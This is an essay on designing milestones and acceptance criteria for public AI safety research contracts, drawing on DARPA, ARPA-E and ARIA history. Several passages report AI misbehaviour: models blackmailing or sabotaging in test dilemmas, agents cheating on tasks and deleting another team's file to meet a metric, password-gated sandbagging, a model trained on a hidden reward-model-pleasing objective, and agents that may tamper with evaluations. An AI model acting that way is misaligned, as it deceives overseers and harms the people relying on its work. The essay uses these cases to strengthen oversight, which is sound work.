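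Training an AI model on cases that resemble the test has a stronger effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well lowered this rate to 15%. When the sample answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of these answers. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits.

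Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. This reached the same score with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on the separate audits. A milestone tied to the first test would have paid the same for both models, although one was safer. The obvious remedy is a second test of a different kind that the contractor can't train for. The second test matters less when the risk is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for a single known trick that makes a model misbehave.

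The AI agents that contractors use can also game a test. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest, in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Faisal describes a run in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The work would have met a criterion that measured only the space freed.

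Models differ enough that an official has reason to ask which agents a contractor uses. The low scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because even a model that never cheated in 25 unrelated scenarios could, at 95% confidence, cheat in as many as 11% of scenarios like them.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. This can cause the opposite error, since a model that cheats can appear to have an ability it lacks. CyberScoop adds that when a user challenged them, models called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of ability, agents will move from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to damaging the evaluation itself. Their analysis is only partial, but running the final test on machines that the contractor's agents can't reach costs little.

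A safety score can also rise without anyone doing safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. On those benchmarks, a contractor could meet a milestone by waiting for a better model. If a contractor's method raises a truthfulness score from 60 to 75, and the next ordinary model scores 74 without the method, the agency has paid for a one-point improvement. So the baseline should be a model of similar general ability, tested at the same time. Reducing cheating may be a better target in this respect, since CyberScoop reports that in AISI's study a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability.

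### An auditing tool and planted flaws

To test a tool for finding hidden problems in a model, an evaluator can plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors using the tool find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues planted such a flaw for Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even by catering to their supposed quirks. One invented quirk was that reward models gave recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

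That result is encouraging about access, but it is weak evidence about false alarms, because the teams weren't also given harmless models built to look suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added such decoys. A model is sandbagging when it hides what it can do. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password, which proved that it still had the ability. The three harmless models could have odd habits but had to perform nearly as well as the original model.

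A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to determine which of five models were sandbagging. It classified one correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

One of the blue team's methods did remove sandbagging, though it was less useful for detecting it. Training a model on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. An agency that wants to know what a model can do may need only the removal, and should word its claim in terms of removal. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden passwords may be easier to defeat than sandbagging that arises on its own. They also had only one blue team and ten models, counting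 those from a practice round, so the results don't establish a success rate.

The blue team's rule for winning is a good starting point for a contract. The team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to any harmless model, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

- Weak criterion: the tool detects the planted flaw in at least four of five test models.
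- Stronger criterion: the evaluator prepares 20 models, some flawed and some harmless, and doesn't reveal how many of each. At least two kinds of flaw are missing from the practice set. Auditors who didn't build the tool use it for a fixed number of hours. They put at least 90% probability on nine in ten of the flawed models and no more than 50% on nine in ten of the harmless ones, with evidence that a referee can follow. A second group with the same hours but without the tool does clearly worse, by a margin fixed in advance.

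A tool that flags every model as flawed would pass the weak version of the criterion. If 10 of the 20 models have flaws, someone who classified each model by tossing a coin would have about a 1 in 8,700 chance of getting at least nine of ten right among both the flawed and the sound models. The test is still small, so a tool that finds nine of ten flaws may have a true detection rate of only about 61%. The test includes a second group of auditors, who work without the tool, because good auditors might find the flaws anyway, and the agency would then be paying the contractor for the auditors' skill.

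The harder problem is that people plant flaws they have thought of. Adding flaws that are missing from the practice set tests whether the tool can handle some novelty, but an evaluator still had to imagine them. A pass is therefore good evidence that the tool finds flaws of roughly these kinds, but weak evidence that it would find a flaw that arises unintentionally during training.

### What an outside expert can settle

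For a claim about a whole frontier model, such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", the agency may have to rely on expert judgment. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrate what such judgment can provide. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the part about models that act against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

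If a safety argument like this were the deliverable, Anthropic would have passed under the criterion "an independent expert agrees that the risk is low" but failed, on the same review, under "an independent expert finds that the argument establishes low risk". The second wording is much better for an agency that wants to reuse the argument, because a conclusion that rests on the model's limited abilities no longer holds when a more capable model arrives.

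Experts can settle many questions about an argument, such as whether a step is missing or whether the evidence for a step is weaker than it looks. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official without access to those examples couldn't have discovered this by reading more carefully.

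Outside evaluators can't always tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, even with extensive access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. A payment that depended on such a threshold would invite a dispute that the parties might be unable to settle even if both acted in good faith.

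The terms of access matter as much as the expert's ability. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed passages from it, but did neither. In the November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. A public contract should give the expert at least that right and let the agency read the full version even when the public can't.

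Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Few people have both expertise and independence, and a small agency may find that every suitable reviewer has worked with the contractor. In that case, the agency can name two or three reviewers before the work starts, have each write a verdict before seeing the others', and publish any disagreements. If the reviewers disagree, the contractor should still receive the payment due for a completed review. An official who can read the reviewers' opinions and ask for more evidence should decide whether to release the model.

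## Revising milestones while the research is under way

Even a well-drafted criterion can go out of date before the contractor meets it. After six months, catching 90 staged attempts might look trivial or impossible, or AI agents might have started using tricks that the test doesn't include. Agencies modeled on DARPA expect this, and their program managers can change the milestones as the work goes on.

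### How an ARPA-style agency manages a project

The US government created DARPA, originally called ARPA, in 1958 in response to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik. It has since created similar agencies for intelligence, energy and health. The energy agency, ARPA-E, is the most useful to study because it let researchers analyze its internal records.

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that program managers at DARPA and ARPA-E come from universities, companies or other parts of government and serve for three to five years. At ARPA-E, a new manager may spend up to 18 months designing a program around a technical target. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) gives the example of an electric-car battery program that aimed for a cost of $250 or less per kilowatt-hour of storage, when lithium-ion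 batteries typically cost $800 to $1,200. The program divided $35 million among ten teams.

Managers also have unusual freedom in choosing teams. About half of the projects ARPA-E funded from 2009 to 2015 would have been rejected if the agency had selected proposals only by ranking outside reviewers' scores. Managers tended to pick proposals that reviewers disagreed about, particularly if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Goldstein and Kearney found that the low-scoring projects ARPA-E funded did as well as the others on short-term measures, though it is too early to say whether they produced more breakthroughs.

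Once work begins, the contractor sends ARPA-E a quarterly report assessing each milestone. The two sides meet to discuss the milestones that are due, and ARPA-E sends its own ratings, which may differ from the contractor's. *GOPHURRS Technical Project Management Aspects*, a set of ARPA-E slides for contractors, defines the colors used in these ratings. The last column below applies them to the log monitor.

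| Rating | Whole project | Single milestone | If the milestone is 90 catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | On track | Complete, with every requirement satisfied | The monitor catches 92 |
| Yellow | Behind schedule, but probably recoverable | Incomplete but still likely, perhaps a little late or a little short of the target | It catches 86, and the team knows why |
| Red | Unlikely to meet its final targets, or so late that recovery is difficult | Missed by a wide margin, or far behind schedule | It catches 40 |

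After a bad rating, the manager and the team discuss why the team fell short. If the target was too ambitious, they may lower, postpone or drop it. If the team passed easily, the manager may make later milestones harder.

That last power can backfire. A team whose monitor catches 90 attempts in month three may not report it until month six, because reporting early could raise the next target from 95 to 98. Economists call this the ratchet effect. ARPA-E partly offsets it because it tends to give more money to projects that are going well. A contractor that has to consent to the change, as under DARPA's milestone agreements, can also ask for a higher payment.

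### DARPA's swings between trust and control

DARPA hasn't always managed research this closely. Fuchs describes several reversals in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*. Jack Ruina, who became director in 1961, valued scientific quality over immediate military use. He let office directors and program managers run their programs, and encouraged them to accept unsolicited proposals and commit money several years ahead.

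George Heilmeier, who took over DARPA in 1975, required every proposal to answer six questions. Three were about what everyone else was doing and what was new. The other three were about how DARPA would measure success, what the milestones and "mid-term exams" were, and how Heilmeier would know the team was making progress. He gave all of DARPA's orders what he called a "wire brushing" to make sure they had concrete deliverables.

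AI researchers met the same demand in the 1980s, when DARPA started a ten-year program called Strategic Computing. DARPA's director at the time, Robert Cooper, thought that a promise to build a "technology base" meant little to anyone outside computing. He reasoned that a goal such as a robotic assistant for pilots needed a target date and benchmarks along the way, according to historians quoted in Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. *Strategic computing at DARPA*, an assessment in a computing journal, judged the program basically sound but perhaps flawed by "overscheduling".

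DARPA gave researchers more discretion again in the 1990s. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, tied funding to go/no-go reviews, typically every six to nine months, and ended projects that missed their milestones. In one program on optical connections for computer chips, teams had nine months to build and demonstrate working devices. The next phase lasted two years and required a measurable result every six months.

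DARPA's total budget stayed about the same under Tether, but the share going to university researchers fell by nearly half. Academic computer scientists protested. *An Endless Frontier Postponed*, a 2005 editorial in *Science* by Lazowska and Patterson, gave two examples of how much computing owed to government-sponsored university research: the internet's basic language, which dated from 1973, and the browser that made the internet popular twenty years later. The U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on the apparent shift away from basic computer science, and Tether testified.

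It is hard to say how much of the fall the milestones caused. Tether also stopped universities and start-ups from leading many bids, classified more of the research and tightened restrictions on foreign citizens, any of which could have driven academics away. Fuchs found that program managers in the office she studied kept doing most of what they had done before, such as looking for promising ideas and funding rival approaches. Her evidence comes from four semiconductor technologies, so it doesn't settle whether the computer scientists were right about their own field.

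But the nine-month deadline suited a company with engineers and a factory better than a professor with three students. An agency that sets one for AI safety research should expect a similar change in who applies. That may be fine for monitors, but it would be a loss for interpretability if the best ideas there come from small groups that can't promise a working tool in nine months.

### What ARPA-E's records show

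ARPA-E's records show in more detail what happens when a program manager can change almost everything. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analyzed the agency's internal data from its first six years for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). The data included 10,227 short proposals, 2,335 full applications and the quarterly ratings of funded projects. The average award was $2.3 million, the largest was $9.1 million, and projects were originally scheduled to last between six months and four years.

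Counting every quarter of every project, ARPA-E gave an overall rating of green 55% of the time, yellow 38% and red 7%. The ratings tended to persist from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red rating was serious but did not necessarily end a project. About a third of red projects improved by the next quarter, and some ran to the end despite several red quarters in a row. ARPA-E did not automatically end projects after a certain number of bad quarters, and the National Academies committee thought this was sensible because a lead researcher might simply have been ill. Most projects (61%) never had a red quarter, and 9% were green throughout.

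At least 45% of ARPA-E projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17% had such changes in at least one quarter per year, on average. The true rates of revision are probably higher, because the database didn't record changes to the target or due date of an existing milestone. On average, ARPA-E added $200,000 to a project's budget and half a year to its schedule.

Early termination was much rarer. ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%. The committee describes all 440 as completed, but elsewhere it says only 234 had finished by the end of 2015. If the larger number includes projects that were still running, the share of finished projects that ended early could be closer to 11%. All but three of the terminated projects were rated red in their last quarter, and the most common reason for termination was missed milestones.

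*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) looks further at how managers used these powers. Managers changed schedules more than anything else and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. Projects whose time or budget had been cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up about the same size. Goldstein and Kearney take this as evidence that active management can make a risky portfolio more productive by cutting off money to weak projects.

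That is plausible, but the data also fit another explanation, which is that the cuts themselves may have damaged the projects. For example, researchers might leave once they hear that the money will run out early. Nobody knows what the terminated projects would have achieved with another year.

The link between milestones and ratings is just as hard to interpret. When a yellow project turned green, the team may have caught up, or the manager may have deleted the milestone the team was missing. Goldstein and Kearney found correlations between milestone changes and ratings but couldn't tell which caused which. The National Academies committee says that finding out would require a record of why each milestone changed and some kind of control group, which is extremely difficult to create in a government program. The record would cost almost nothing, and an agency that funds safety research could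 start keeping one with its first contract.

The same problem affects a finding about staff turnover. Managers stay so briefly that 70% of projects had at least one change of manager. These projects were no more likely than others to end early or finish with a red rating. But the new manager helped decide the final rating, so one with lower standards could hide any damage from the handover.

These studies also share several contributors. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the National Academies committee, and Goldstein and Kearney were its consultants before the four wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* together. They know the agency well, but their papers shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

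### The case for tolerating early failure

Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) gives a reason to worry about frequent reviews. Manso distinguished between improving a known method and exploring a new one. Short-term pay for performance and strict termination rules work well for the first. Exploration involves wasted effort and early failures, so a contract meant to encourage it has to tolerate them and reward success later.

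Suppose a team is building a monitor that will be tested at two milestones, and the agency will pay a total of $400,000 if it passes both. The team can use a familiar method, which has an even chance of passing each time, or try a new idea that has a one-in-four chance of being right. If the idea is right, the monitor passes both milestones. If it is wrong, the monitor fails the first, and the team returns to the familiar method for the second.

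| Contract | Average pay with the familiar method | Average pay with the new idea |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000, then $300,000; the team continues after an early failure | $200,000 | $212,500 |
| $100,000, then $300,000; an early failure ends the contract | $125,000 | $100,000 |
| $200,000 each time; the team continues after an early failure | $200,000 | $175,000 |

The agency would prefer that the team try the new idea, which raises the chance of passing the second milestone from 50% to 62.5%. Only the first contract gives the team a reason to try it. The team would earn more from the familiar method if the contract ended after an early failure or paid too much of the money early. Tolerating early failure would also protect a team that doesn't work hard, which is why the second payment needs to be large.

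The best-known evidence comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who mostly relied on the National Institutes of Health. The Hughes institute funds "people, not projects", so its scientists can change direction when they like, and its first review is lenient. The other scientists had to define the aims of each project in advance. *Incentives and Creativity* estimated that Hughes funding led scientists to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. Hughes scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their own worst earlier work. We would expect more hits and more flops from people taking bigger risks.

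The Hughes institute chose its scientists, though, and may have spotted talent that their earlier records didn't show. It also gave them generous funding, so freedom can't explain all of their success. And the study measured citations, which are a poor guide to whether a safety method works.

Azoulay and colleagues reply that the ARPA agencies do take freedom away from researchers, but give it to program managers, who explore by choosing the problem and the mix of teams. One DARPA manager told Fuchs that he had persuaded the director to let him fund six teams because nobody knew which technology would win, if any. If he had funded only four, he might have left out the one that worked. Each team could lose its funding, but the program could still succeed if five of the six failed.

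This reply works if the manager knows which directions are worth exploring. A manager can fund six kinds of log monitor, including some strange ones, and use the test to choose among them. But every team still faces the second contract in the table, so a team that finds a better idea in month four has good reason to ignore it. In interpretability, researchers often learn what to look for only while doing the research, and a manager who visits every three months can't do that exploring for them. For interpretability work, the agency would do better to review progress less often and hold back more of the money for later results.

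### Which safety problems suit an ARPA

Azoulay and colleagues also argue that a problem suits this kind of agency only if the mission has quantifiable goals, broken into smaller goals whose progress somebody can track. They doubt that a US program for "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain" would qualify, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain.

Several safety problems pass:

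- **Monitoring AI agents.** The program could aim to catch 99% of staged attempts at one false alarm per 10,000 sessions, and track both numbers every quarter.
- **Resisting attacks.** It could measure how many hours skilled testers need to get a dangerous answer out of a model, and try to raise that from ten hours to a thousand.
- **Confining agents with verified software.** It could count the components that have proofs, and the ways out that attackers still find.

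Interpretability passes only when the goal is narrow. "Understand how AI models reason" has the same defect as the brain program. "Find a planted flaw in half the time" is measurable, but the auditing experiments showed that finding planted flaws is only weak evidence of being able to find natural ones. The manager would have to keep checking whether progress on the measure still means progress on the problem.

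Milestones are a poor fit for the search for unknown dangers, because nobody can say what fraction of them a team has found. They are also a poor fit for the question of whether a future model would still act as its overseers intend once it is more capable than they are. An agency can count experiments on that question, but nobody has a way to measure how close the field is to an answer. Azoulay and colleagues' own survey of funding methods describes a better fit for such problems, in which the funder names the area and then leaves researchers free, as the Gates Foundation does.

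They add that the technology should exist but be relatively unexplored, and that private firms should have trouble bringing it to market. Some robustness work may not meet the second condition, because AI companies already have commercial reasons to stop customers from tricking their chatbots. A public agency would add more by working on attacks that matter to the public but cost the company little.

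An agency that applies this test risks keeping only the concerns it can measure and calling the result an AI safety program. The test shows whether a problem suits one style of management, not how important the problem is.

### Targets that expire

A quantified target also has to stay meaningful until the work is done. Battery costs change slowly enough for that. AI abilities often don't.

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which an AI system must work out how unfamiliar environments operate. When ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

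An official who wrote "reaches 50% on ARC-AGI-3" into a three-year contract in March would have expected the target to require a breakthrough. By November, a contractor could have met it by paying for an OpenAI subscription. Because designing a program can take up to 18 months, a manager who began designing one around the target in March might not even have signed the first contract by November. The two November scores also show that a threshold is ambiguous unless the contract names the test setup.

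ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure safety, but general ability affects most safety work. If the log monitor's hundred attempts come from the best agent available in March, a pass in November is weak evidence that the monitor works on the agents the agency's staff are using by then. The contract could instead require the evaluator to stage the attempts with the strongest agent released at least 60 days before the test. The target would then rise as agents improve, without anyone having to renegotiate it.

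A contractor whose $300,000 depends on 90 catches takes a risk if the target can change, because it can't know in March what it will face in November. Paying the contractor for completing the test, whatever the result, removes most of that risk, and the agency still learns how much less effective its defenses have become.

Some changes are too large for any formula. If new agents stop leaving readable logs altogether, a better log monitor is the wrong thing to build, and the manager needs the power to redirect the project or cancel it, as ARIA cancelled a safety award. Quarterly reviews are probably frequent enough for the manager to notice such a change, though an annual review would not have been enough for ARC-AGI-3.

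### Lowering a target without hiding a failure

A manager who can change a milestone to correct a bad target can also change it so that a failing project passes. Suppose the milestone requires the monitor to catch 90 of 100 attempts, but it catches only 60. The manager then changes the milestone to 90 of 100 attempts "of the types the monitor was designed for". The target is still 90 and the project is now rated as on track, but the agency has bought a much weaker tool.

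A program manager has reasons both to resist this and to go along with it. Goldstein and Kearney point out that managers on three-year terms have no career at the agency to protect, so they don't need a record of safe choices. But Azoulay and colleagues note that a manager may leave before anyone knows whether the program worked. Many managers also hope for a prominent job afterwards, and a program that ends on green looks better on a résumé.

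The agency itself may prefer easy targets. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology by the first acting leader of the US health research agency ARPA-H, warns that pressure for quick results pushes agencies like it toward problems with ready solutions. The essay reports an unofficial consensus that only about 5% to 30% of programs should succeed. An agency whose programs rarely fail is probably choosing easy problems.

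ARPA-E's ratings look much better than that, with 61% of projects never rated red. The comparison isn't exact, because a project can meet every technical milestone and still fail commercially, and the essay is about programs rather than projects. But the gap does mean that an outsider can learn very little from uniformly green ratings. The same would be true of a safety program whose contractors all met their milestones.

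The essay suggests recording a forecast of each project's chances before it starts and tracking how often projects fail. If a manager gives ten projects a 30% chance each and nine succeed, either the manager is a poor forecaster or the targets moved. To tell which, the agency has to keep the original target on file with every later version, including the date and reason for each change. The final report can then compare the result with both the original and revised targets. For the weakened monitor, it would show that the tool met its revised target and caught 60 of the original 100 attempts.

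Somebody other than the manager should also approve any change that makes a milestone easier. A second approval will slow things down, so it makes sense to let the manager raise targets, move dates by a few weeks or swap one experiment for another without it. The US Energy Department's office for large clean-energy demonstrations had a similar safeguard, using independent assessments at key points to reduce internal bias. GAO reports that the office lost 85% of its staff in the first half of 2025, including every independent assessor. A safeguard that depends on a few employees can disappear quickly, which is a reason to write the second approval into the contract.

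The same office also shows the opposite danger, that the government can end projects too easily. By November 2025, it had marked 35 of the office's roughly 100 projects for termination. The Federation of American Scientists' *When Ambition Meets Reality* blames a standard clause that let the department end an award for its own convenience, which gave a later administration "an easy kill switch." Some staff had objected strenuously to the clause, and the department could have used more flexible agreements or asked for an exception. It kept the clause mostly because it had always used it.

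Safety research faces the same risk, since a new government may dislike the subject or a finding may embarrass a powerful company. An agency still needs to be able to stop work that is not making progress. The contract can let it do so after a missed go/no-go milestone, or when the program manager gives a written technical reason and a second reviewer agrees. It can also require the agency to pay for the steps already completed. Under these terms, a team can report a bad result in month four without giving anyone an excuse to cancel the rest of the work.

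## What public AI safety programs asked for and received

An agency can also end a project before signing a contract. In 2025 ARIA, the British research agency, invited teams to compete for a single £18 million award for AI safety research. It then cancelled the competition because its organisers had concluded that ordinary AI progress would soon deliver much of what the award was meant to fund.

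The award was almost a third of the £59 million in funding for Safeguarded AI, a program that aims to provide mathematical guarantees of safety. American agencies have paid for narrower work, such as developing detectors for sabotaged models, and some of their programs are old enough that we can see what happened to the results.

### What ARIA set out to build

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program started in mid-2024. Its founding idea was that a very capable AI system shouldn't act on the world directly. People would keep it in a secure facility and use it to make narrower products, each with a proof that the product is safe for its intended use. ARIA called the system of checks a "gatekeeper".

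ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from April of that year, explains how the parts would fit together. For an electricity grid, it might go like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, including how unsure they are about demand and the weather.
2. They write a safety specification, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout.
3. A more powerful AI, confined to a secure computer, designs a controller for the grid and produces a certificate, which is evidence that the controller stays within the limit.
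4. A proof checker accepts or rejects the certificate. If the check fails, a backup controller takes over, which performs less well but comes with stronger guarantees.

As with the compression library, the proof covers only what people wrote into the model and the specification, so a lot depends on the first two steps.

ARIA split the work into three technical areas. The first would build tools for writing the models and specifications. The second would train AI systems to help write the models, reason about them, verify safety and design the controllers. The third would test this work in fields such as energy, transport and healthcare. The £18 million was for the second area, where ARIA wanted to disprove the claim that AI with provable safety could never compete economically with AI without it.

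### The terms of the £18 million award

ARIA ran the competition in two phases. In April it offered a total of £1 million for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and warned that it might fund nobody. In June it opened the main competition to everyone with a second call, also published as *Safeguarded AI* (2025).

Applicants proposed draft milestones, which ARIA would finalize with the winner at the start of the project. DARPA similarly lets contractors draft their own exit criteria. But ARIA's call describes the milestones as something for the team to report against, not as triggers for payment. ARIA also encouraged applicants to list many research directions, "knowing that you will want to drop most of them".

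The requirements for metrics were more demanding. For each of the four technical objectives, applicants had to propose a quantitative measure and find out how well off-the-shelf tools scored on it. They then had to forecast how scores on each measure would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI as well as their own work.

The forecast is worth requesting in other programs because it separates the team's own contribution from gains that ordinary models would bring anyway. In an invented example, if an applicant expects general progress to raise a score from 20 to 50 by the end of 2027, and its own research to raise it to 80, ARIA can see before it spends anything that the award would buy 30 points rather than 60.

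Most of the application wasn't about technical work at all. Applicants had up to ten pages for five technical questions and up to forty for nine questions about the organization. ARIA feared that the research could be dangerous in the wrong hands if it succeeded. It therefore required:

- a UK-based nonprofit, which meant that a company or university could take part only through a separate organization
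- a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about the technology served humanity and society
- world-class cybersecurity
- at least £3.6 million of conditional funding from other sources, or 20% of ARIA's award.

An outsider can confirm that a board exists, but nobody can confirm in advance that it would block a profitable but dangerous release. ARIA dealt with this mainly through selection, by reading the plans and interviewing the people behind them, and did not try to quantify good governance.

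The rest of the program also had milestones that depended on the winner. The machine learning team was supposed to sign off on the requirements of the teams building the software and user interfaces by May 2026. In autumn 2027, those teams were supposed to hand their code over to the machine learning team to maintain. Without a winner, those milestones would have to change too.

### Why ARIA stopped the selection

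ARIA explained its decision in an interview with the program's director, David Dalrymple, on 28 November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes him as saying that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Evaluations by METR showed the same pattern across the last four or five models. Many of the abilities the £18 million would have paid for now seemed likely to arrive soon "by default".

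Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. It hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so close to the 1 October application deadline. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call.

The £18 million went to the first technical area, the tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised program thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann gives the pace of AI development as the reason. Ammann had helped run the program from the start and took over as director, while Dalrymple became its technical advisor.

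ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for applications in fields such as energy and transport. It had originally planned to show that companies could offer powerful AI more safely than through a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". Existing projects could finish as scheduled, and a few might get extensions.

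This second change is more worrying for anyone writing safety milestones. A team working on the grid could have built an excellent controller with a valid proof, met every milestone, and still finished too late to influence how companies released their most powerful models. No acceptance criterion can prevent this, because the contract doesn't govern those releases.

### Good management, or a warning about milestones?

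There is a strong case that ARIA managed this well. Many public bodies would have carried on, because cancelling looks like failure. ARIA had said publicly that it might fund nobody, and it had no contract to break. If it had signed in December and reached the same conclusion six months later, it would have spent £4.5 million by then, assuming even spending over two years. Instead, it put the money into tools that should become more useful as AI improves.

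Dalrymple's forecast was also right in one respect, since general-purpose models have become very good at formal proofs, as the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. But proof writing was only part of the second technical area, and AI models that are good at it won't necessarily be able to accurately model a power grid. A nonprofit with a public-interest board and exceptional security was also never going to appear on its own. ARIA dropped the plan for one along with the work that AI progress had overtaken, though it could have kept the nonprofit.

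The cancellation also hurt applicants. Up to five teams had grants to prepare their proposals. Anyone else who wrote fifty pages and arranged £3.6 million did so without that help, and might be less willing to apply to the next call.

The episode can also be read as a problem of timing. Fewer than eight months passed between the April call and the November interview, yet the award was supposed to run until the end of 2027. Capable officials had specifically asked for forecasts of AI progress, and their design still went out of date before the work began. An ordinary agency that needs a year to award a contract should expect its design to be even more out of date.

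The two readings are compatible, since ARIA made a good decision about a target that had quickly lost its relevance. Officials can give their own programs the same freedom to stop early.

### What the program promises now

In the thesis, Ammann promises an open-source toolkit that large groups of AI agents can use to write software, models and proofs that people can trust. Ammann also promises demonstrations on real systems, starting with cybersecurity. The program will succeed in the narrow sense if it produces "credible proof points" before it ends in 2027. The larger hope is that other people will use the tools afterwards.

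The safety goal has changed too. In the original thesis, the goal was to build agreement that powerful AI should be released only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the program aims to make society more resilient instead. Secure software would help with that, but it is a different benefit from controlling how companies release AI.

To keep targets from becoming outdated, ARIA plans to set new ones every eight weeks, so each has to stay relevant for about two months rather than two years. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call from May, provides for three to six "blue teams" that build security software with machine-checked proofs. In each cycle, a blue team builds and verifies software for six weeks, then a separate red team attacks it for one week. In the last week, the blue team reviews the attacks and agrees on a new target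 with ARIA.

ARIA expects two to four people per team, so a six-week cycle provides less than half a person-year of work. By comparison, verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of about 9,300 lines, took around 27 person-years. The plan therefore depends on AI doing most of the proving, and ARIA budgets up to £200,000 of computing per team per cycle on average. Research that needs a year of thought before it produces anything would fit this schedule badly.

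In one of ARIA's example targets, a team would prove that everything an AI system produces, including its commands to other software, passes through a fixed series of checks before it has any effect. ARIA states that the proof wouldn't show that the checks themselves are any good.

The red team is meant to find such problems. DARPA's earlier HACMS program gives some reason for optimism, because software with formally verified parts withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

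ARIA also uses different contracts for its blue and red teams. Blue teams receive research funding, while the red team gets a service contract with acceptance criteria and payment milestones tied to the cycles. This is sensible because a report every eight weeks is much easier to specify than a research result. The red team's budget is £2–3 million, or roughly £90,000 per attack across four blue teams and seven cycles, though the quality of the attacks will matter more than their number.

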